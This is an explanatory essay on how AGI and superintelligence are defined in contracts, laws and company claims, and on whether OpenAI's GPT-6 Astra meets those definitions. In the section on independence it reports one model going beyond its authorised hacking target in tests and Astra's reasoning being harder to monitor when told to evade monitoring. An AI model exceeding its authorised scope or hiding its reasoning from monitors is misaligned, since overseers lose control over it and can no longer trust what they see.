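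There are other reasons to keep the term AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that privacy and fairness are also contested and that arguing about them can be healthy, and nobody proposes that researchers stop working on privacy. The early AGI researchers needed a way to talk about machines with broader abilities than most AI, and that need remains. Goldfeder and colleagues replaced AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", but they still had to say which tasks counted.

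The critics have the better case about research goals. A team told to make its model "more general" could add languages, improve its memory or teach it to use a robot arm, and call any of these a success. With a specific goal, such as making the model remember a user's instructions for a month, the team knows what to build and can find out whether it has succeeded. But AGI is still a useful name for the larger subject, provided that anyone who claims a system has reached it says whose definition they are using.

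## What happens when companies, contracts and laws use the terms?

Companies that sign a contract about AGI may need to settle what the term means, even if researchers still disagree. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies revised the test more than once and then dropped it. Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining AGI by regulating measurable properties, although in 2026 the US government began calling all AI "super intelligence".

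### Microsoft's rights would end at AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Their contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

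The contract uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter with one small change. The Charter refers to "systems", so a collection of narrow programs might meet its definition together, while the contract's "a system" suggests that a single system has to do most of the work by itself. The contract otherwise leaves open the same questions as the Charter, such as which humans and how much work.

VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that the resulting system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". An IP (intellectual property) license grants rights such as using a model in a product. Microsoft could therefore sell systems OpenAI built before reaching AGI, but not the AGI system itself.

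The clause probably seemed unlikely to matter in 2019, when AGI looked remote. As the models improved, it gave OpenAI a reason to say it had reached AGI and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw OpenAI's power to decide alone as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried about a premature announcement. Fortune also described the definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". That version is much easier to satisfy, because a system wouldn't need a robot body and would only have to match people.

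### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial condition. In a report that Willison quotes, The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

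The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion profit requirement as an addition to the older definition of AGI, so a system would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn that profit. People often summarise the change as defining AGI by the profit alone. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

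Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on much more than what a system can do. If a system does a billion hours of paid work a year, and OpenAI charges $15 an hour for work that costs it $5, OpenAI makes $10 billion a year and reaches $100 billion in ten years. If a rival releases an equally good system and the price falls to $6, OpenAI makes $1 billion a year and needs a century to reach the same total. The system has the same breadth, depth and independence in both cases. A narrow system could also pass the profit test by itself, for instance by being extremely good at choosing which advertisements to show people.

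Even measuring this would be harder than it sounds, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Somebody would have to forecast what a system could earn, and the two companies had opposing incentives over how high that forecast should be.

The test makes more sense as a way to protect investors. OpenAI had capped its early backers' returns, and $100 billion was roughly the total they could receive. Under the reported terms, Microsoft couldn't lose its rights until OpenAI had technology capable of earning enough to pay its investors in full. An investor could reasonably ask for this, but it has little to do with whether a machine is generally intelligent.

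### The expert panel

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit business in October 2025, and the two companies renegotiated the AGI clause in their contract at the same time. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft jointly announced on October 28 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new terms also made less of their agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached.

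| | Before October 28, 2025 | From October 28, 2025 | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Nobody has to |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclude AGI | Last through 2032 and include AGI, but are exclusive only until AGI | Last through 2032 and are not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Continue until AGI | Continue until the panel verifies AGI, though spread over a longer time | Continue through 2030, up to a fixed total |

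Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October agreement, these would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would no longer have lost its rights to the models if AGI was declared, but it could still have lost a lot of money, because its payments from OpenAI also depended on the panel's decision. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters column from before the clause ended, put those payments at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

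The panel prevented OpenAI from ending the payments by its own declaration alone. However, the panel could only verify a declaration, so it would have had nothing to do if OpenAI never made one. The announcement included neither the panel members' names nor a definition of AGI. The choice of members might well have decided the result, since experts disagree about the same evidence. A panel of Chen, Belkin and their colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, would probably have approved a declaration that Gary Marcus and his co-authors would have rejected.

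The heads of the two companies also disagreed, and neither seemed to think highly of the term. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. Late that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI", but that it had not changed the world much. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10%. Both remarks appear in the Reuters column.

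In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they abandoned both two months later.

### How the clause ended

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft published the same terms. Neither list mentions AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was dead. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies had dropped it, that the independent panel was gone, and that OpenAI might never have to announce reaching AGI. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said there was "no contractual AGI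 triggering anymore", according to TechTrenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Articles that still describe the panel as waiting to rule on AGI are out of date.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft feared this plan would break the companies' existing agreement. The companies do not seem to have made the change because of any discovery about AI.

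The Reuters column compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the risk of a disaster in return for regular payments. Early bonds were vague, and after a hurricane in 2008 one reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Many newer bonds depend on something anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs also rely on a checkable event when they promise an extra payment if the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

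Precise triggers can miss what people care about. A slow storm may flood a city while the wind gauge stays below the limit, and the insurer then gets nothing. The Charter's wording for AGI describes something people care about but is very hard to apply. The profit test is easier to apply but could misclassify the machine. The companies no longer needed to decide whether the machine was AGI once they had a fixed end date and a cap.

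An AGI milestone may still decide whether Amazon pays OpenAI. In February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. GeekWire examined Amazon's filings and found that a certain event would force Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, but the definition of that event is blacked out. If the event is AGI, OpenAI would receive money for reaching it, whereas under the old Microsoft contract it would have stopped paying money out. Either arrangement would reward OpenAI for saying that it had reached AGI, which is a good reason to let someone else decide whether it has.

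### The EU regulates the properties separately

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers the most capable AI models without using the term AGI. It has separate definitions that deal with independence, breadth and something close to depth.

To count as an AI system under the Act, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. The Act's introductory notes explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. This standard is very low, so a chatbot that answers one question meets it, as does an agent that works unsupervised for a week. The condition helps separate AI from ordinary software but doesn't grade how independent a system is.

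The Act defines a "general-purpose" model by its breadth. The model must be one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, which leaves the same gap as the word "most" in the "Levels of AGI" matrix. Under a rule of thumb the European Commission issued in 2025 to fill that gap, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took ten times that many operations, because it does just one thing.

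The Act's closest equivalent to depth is "high-impact capabilities", which place a general-purpose model in a stricter class for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it compares models with each other rather than with people. If every model were worse than an average adult at everything, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities. A model that outperformed every person at most tasks could in principle lose the description once much better models existed, even though its own abilities had not changed.

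Because "most advanced" is hard to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate this number with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the number of arithmetic operations in training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

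Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for training, nearly four times the threshold. A model with a tenth as many parameters and the same training text would have used about 3.8 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the stricter class. In doing so, the Commission can consider how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks, which tools it can use and how many businesses use it. Independence therefore matters more in this decision than in the Act's basic definition of an AI system. Developers in the stricter class have to test their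 models for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The number of operations is a crude guide to ability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. A developer just under the limit also has a reason to stay there, much as OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI. But the developer can count the operations during training, and a regulator can check the count. It would have been harder to check whether OpenAI had passed "most economically valuable work". That is a considerable advantage for a law that has to apply to many companies, even if the models it covers only roughly match the dangerous ones.

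### "Super intelligence" in the United States

US lawmakers have also used measurable thresholds. California's law on advanced AI, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models that are designed for general use and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The law's definition of these models does not include whether they are AGI.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the same month does define "artificial superintelligence", in terms of all three properties. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It must also potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The standard of depth is surprisingly low, because a system that only matched people at most tasks could qualify, while Morris and colleagues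 would require it to beat every human. Most definitions of superintelligence leave out the danger of losing control. Including it suits a law about risk but makes it harder to test whether a system qualifies.

A year later President Trump gave the term a much wider meaning. On September 29, 2026, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text, which describes today's technologies as far exceeding what people envisioned when the older term came into use. That is doubtful, at least about breadth, because the 1955 Dartmouth proposal described machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence.

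MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that SI in the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, which Congress adopted in 2020, includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A system therefore doesn't need exceptional abilities to count as SI. An email filter would count because it predicts which messages are spam.

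The new name seems to be mainly about public opinion. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times says the aim is to improve increasingly negative views of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter controls on AI and 73% opposed a new data centre in their community.

The order doesn't change existing laws, regulations or contracts, but it gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a legal definition of SI and assess whether existing laws should use it. If Congress defined superintelligence as the order does, a law adopting the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on developing it would also prohibit new spam filters.

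In December, some federal agencies still wrote "AI" instead of "superintelligence", although Trump had called people who don't use his term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Giella notes that superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while Trump explained his choice by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super".

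### What the United States and China agreed to call it

Trump used the new name in talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents.

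According to White House documents that BelTA's *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* quotes in Russian, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to call the relevant new technologies "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that they agreed on the name.

China was more cautious in public. AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* quotes a foreign ministry statement that China "respects the US side's wording". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name, and it kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. This looks like politeness about another country's term rather than a decision to adopt it.

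Both governments were apparently talking about the same thing, so the difference in wording matters less than it might seem. The September announcements don't limit the dialogue to machines that outperform all humans. If an ordinary AI agent broke into another country's computers, that would presumably be a reason to use the new channel.

The meaning of the term would matter more if the two countries made a promise about weapons, such as agreeing that people must always control any super intelligence their armies use. If the term meant only AI beyond human ability, the promise would not cover the weapons armies have now and would be close to worthless.

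### Superintelligence as the name of a team

Companies were using "superintelligence" in their own ways before Trump adopted it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, combined the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. The next month he told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". This definition requires maximum breadth and more depth than any human has. Like many such definitions, it leaves unclear whether the AI must surpass the best individuals or everyone working together.

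Zuckerberg's public letter of July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, focuses more on who directs the AI than on what it can do. He wanted to give everyone a superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with using it centrally to automate all valuable work. The AI would have enormous breadth and depth, but he did not say how much it could do without asking its users. He also wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, which would require a good deal of independence if it went far.

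Microsoft uses "superintelligence" in almost the opposite sense. The October 2025 agreement with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, and nine days later Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team. He called its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted systems that focus on particular problems, usually within one field, and he rejected the idea of an unlimited, highly autonomous entity.

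Suleyman claimed only depth, and deliberately limited breadth and independence. His main example was medicine. Microsoft had tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system reached the right diagnosis in about 85% of them, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, so the test probably made the gap look larger than it would be in a hospital. But even a system that diagnosed patients better than every doctor in the world would be "Superhuman Narrow AI" in the "Levels of AGI" matrix, in the same cell as AlphaFold. It would not meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence either.

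Neither company claimed to have built a superintelligence when it named its team. In late 2026, more than a year after Meta named its labs, the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, still described superintelligence as something in the near future. Giella reports that Wang urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits.

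## Was the claim of September 2026 that AGI had arrived correct?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Using the word could not end any payments between OpenAI and Microsoft, because their contract no longer depended on AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man defined AGI. Astra meets only the easier definitions that other people have written down, and earlier models had already met most of those.

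### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman hedged at the briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that AGI had arrived, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Brockman also guessed that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might be about this model".

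"For me personally, I do think we're there", Greg Brockman said of AGI in Ben Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters much the same but left readers to decide for themselves, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The newspaper Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that the company had reached AGI.

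Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview, Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports. Sources' *Trailer* scheduled the interview for September 1.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X on September 6, "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'*. That time he was answering a specific question, whether an AI could build a billion-dollar business. If he was right in March, AGI arrived months before GPT-6 Astra.

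Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly had one, since OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips, which he mentioned in his announcement, but that doesn't show his claim was wrong.

Brockman then reshared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). This made his claim even harder to test. No result for Astra could refute it, because the era could always begin with the next model. The narrower claim that Astra is an AGI can be checked against the evidence for its breadth, depth and independence.

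### Breadth: one model with two scores

The most impressive evidence for Astra's breadth is its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference.

In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. In the other harness, the "provider adapter", OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit within the model's input limit. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses, with different amounts of reasoning before each move.

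| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered far more than extra reasoning. Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

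Astra's score of 62.7% depends on how many actions it took as well as which levels it finished, so it isn't the share of games Astra won. An AI could get about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline (1 ÷ 1.26² = 0.63), or by matching the baseline on some levels and getting stuck on the rest. The second seems more likely for Astra, because ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, keeping its reasoning mainly helped Astra understand the games.

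The 99.9% is a fair score for Astra as a system. People also remember their last move, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the changed settings do not specifically target this test. Any developer using OpenAI's models can turn them on. However, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra could not do.

OpenAI's comparison with its previous model was less fair. The announcement put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web explains that Sol got its score in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement. A good harness also helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% but cleared every level in one that Nvidia built.

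With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median among those who completed each level. Excluding people who didn't finish a level makes the comparison harder for Astra.

However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The cost doesn't make Astra's play any worse, but it matters if AGI must learn as efficiently as a person and efficiency includes computing as well as moves.

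Astra seemed to learn rather than guess. It invented a compact shorthand for recording where objects were and what each control did. In a third harness, where it could run its own code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added combat rules and a model of how the patrols moved. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

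ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because its games are so much simpler than the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark covers one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

Other results better show Astra's range. OpenAI tested it on programming, medicine, biology, design and reading the printed scores of string quartets, where Astra's accuracy was 0.84, up from 0.19 for Sol. Few people could attempt all of these tasks. The results are good evidence of breadth at a modest standard, but the definitions of AGI that require more breadth also require more depth.

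### Depth: FrontierMath and the missing work test

Astra's depth is clearest in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for Sol. Hardly any mathematician could do as well, because the problems come from many specialised fields.

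Astra also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186, which no person had managed alone.

Astra's lead was smaller or absent on other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its overall ability would therefore find it hard to deny the label to Fable 5.1, or even to Sol.

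OpenAI also kept changing the figures in its announcement. Fortune's Emily Forlini compared saved copies and found five altered results, according to The Next Web. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. If Astra's score stayed the same, its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few points between runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Neither explanation casts much doubt on Astra's strength in mathematics, but small leads in launch tables deserve little weight.

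OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the most relevant test was GDPval, the company's own benchmark for such work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials contained no GDPval score, which is a strange omission.

An independent result suggests that Astra may not have improved much there. On a test that Artificial Analysis weights by economic importance, Astra's rating was roughly 80 Elo points lower than its predecessor's, although it gained about as much on long office projects. In Elo, a rating system from chess, an 80-point gap means that the lower-rated model should win about 39% of direct comparisons. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work also suggests that Astra's depth in mathematics did not extend to ordinary professional jobs.

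### A proof by another model

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced the proof that the Navier-Stokes equations can break down. This does not confirm the claim that AGI had arrived because, as the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model found the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

Astra translated a long argument into a form that a computer can check. That is impressive and is evidence of Astra's ability, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the argument itself. Another OpenAI model found it, which shows only that the company could build a better model than Astra.

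The proof gives some support to Brockman's vaguer claim about an "era", since that claim also covers the next model. The proof is extraordinary, but it is evidence of depth in mathematics, and the internal model would still need separate evidence of breadth and independence.

### Independence: three tests of working alone

OpenAI designed Astra to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Three of its tests bear on how well it can do this without help.

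| Test | What the AI has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with many steps | 41.4% | 18.1% |

The OSWorld figure includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 72.6% of them. Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for Sol. The improvement on AutomationBench was large, but if the score is a success rate, Astra still failed nearly three workflows in five. An employer would not know in advance which workflows would fail, so someone would need to check them all.

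These tests can't separate independence from depth. An agent may fail because the work is too hard, or because it needed a person to answer a question or point out a mistake halfway through. OpenAI didn't publish results for the same tasks with and without a person available to help, which would show how much supervision matters.

The evidence on whether Astra stops when it should was more encouraging. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives models difficult or impossible hacking tasks. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also says Astra asks questions when the answer could change the result and waits for a person before consequential decisions.

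But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. This is a reason to give Astra less permission to act alone, though it doesn't reduce Astra's ability to do so. The three scores in the table are a better guide to that ability. They show that Astra can often finish a job by itself but is far from reliable.

### The tests that nobody gave Astra

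On September 10 the AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference series, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers had no generally accepted test for AGI.

Many of the proposed tests had not been run on Astra. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The Society concluded that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

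Several of the older tests, such as Wozniak's coffee test, require a body, and the Society's list also includes benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. OpenAI's launch results include no tests of either kind. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid to do. That would be close to a direct test of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, but running it properly would take a lot of time and money.

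Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived before anyone had collected much of the evidence for it. Astra's missing test results are gaps in that evidence and don't count as failures.

### Ten tasks and a bet

The Society also included a test that a sceptic and an optimist had agreed on in advance. In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) sets out the terms. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if AI meets that threshold, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Both accept that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

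Four tasks are described as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient people. The tasks seem to be listed in that order.

| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
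| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

Ten separate specialist systems would not win the bet, but developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the result. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

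On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (*On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums discussion). Three days later he estimated that Astra might succeed at one or two (*Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Diario TI, 2026). The video-game task is an obvious candidate because of ARC-AGI-3. Checking proofs may be another, though the amended rules require success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

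One or two tasks is far short of eight, but eight is a very high standard. A system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the hardest four. Even if it could check every proof, it would also have to write a prizewinning book or screenplay or make a Nobel-level discovery. Almost no human could pass, so failing the test as a whole doesn't show that a system lacks human-level intelligence.

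The easier tasks are more informative. If Marcus's estimate is right, Astra had yet to accomplish at least four of the six tasks that ordinary adults or experts can do. That would be a serious weakness in a supposed AGI. But Marcus has an interest in the result, and his estimate was not a formal test. Testing Astra on a hundred new films and novels would be more useful.

### The case for Astra and the case against

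The research company Forrester made one of the better arguments that AGI had arrived in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester used criteria it had published in August 2025, so it could not have chosen them to suit Astra. It had defined AGI as software that acts autonomously towards goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It had also predicted that a first stage, "competent AGI", would appear between 2026 and 2030.

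Forrester judged that Astra narrowly met the standard. The model had written its own software libraries during a game, and it had noticed gaps in its knowledge and corrected itself. However, its learning lasted only one session, and the analysts called collaboration "the thin leg" of the case because current models can clarify goals with people, but not reliably.

The first stage requires much less breadth and independence than the general definition seemed to, because it allows a system to work in a specific domain under close supervision. Many people would call such a system a capable assistant. Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria early, but readers who see only "AGI is here" will probably imagine something much more powerful.

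Supporters have a stronger point about learning. Critics had long argued that language models only seemed general because they had been trained on so many examples of everything. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar tasks, and Astra did far better on it than any earlier model. Critics who treated the earlier low scores as important would be changing the standard unfairly if they ignored this result.

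Marcus called Astra a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where a computer can check the answers. The results so far fit this prediction fairly well. Astra got nearly full marks in mathematics and in games with definite rules, but did much worse on office workflows. Marcus also objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

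Walsh said he was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, because AI's abilities are so uneven. But one such failure would refute only a claim that Astra can do everything people can.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a different objection in Information Age. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition of AGI or way to measure it. This is a good reason to reject a confident announcement, but not to conclude that Astra falls short, since nobody can show that without a definition either. Some definitions are clear enough to apply, though, and a vague one can still rule out obvious cases.

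### Which definitions did Astra meet?

| Definition | Did Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: a wide range of tasks at a low standard | Yes | So did the chatbots of 2023 |
| "Emerging AGI" in the "Levels of AGI" matrix | Yes | So did the chatbots of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, judged by behaviour | Yes, on their reading of the evidence | They thought earlier models had already met it |
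| Forrester's first stage | Yes, narrowly | It allows close supervision in one domain |
| "Competent AGI": at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Undecided, but probably not | Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on a wide enough range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | Undecided, but probably not | It would need a full score for long-term memory |
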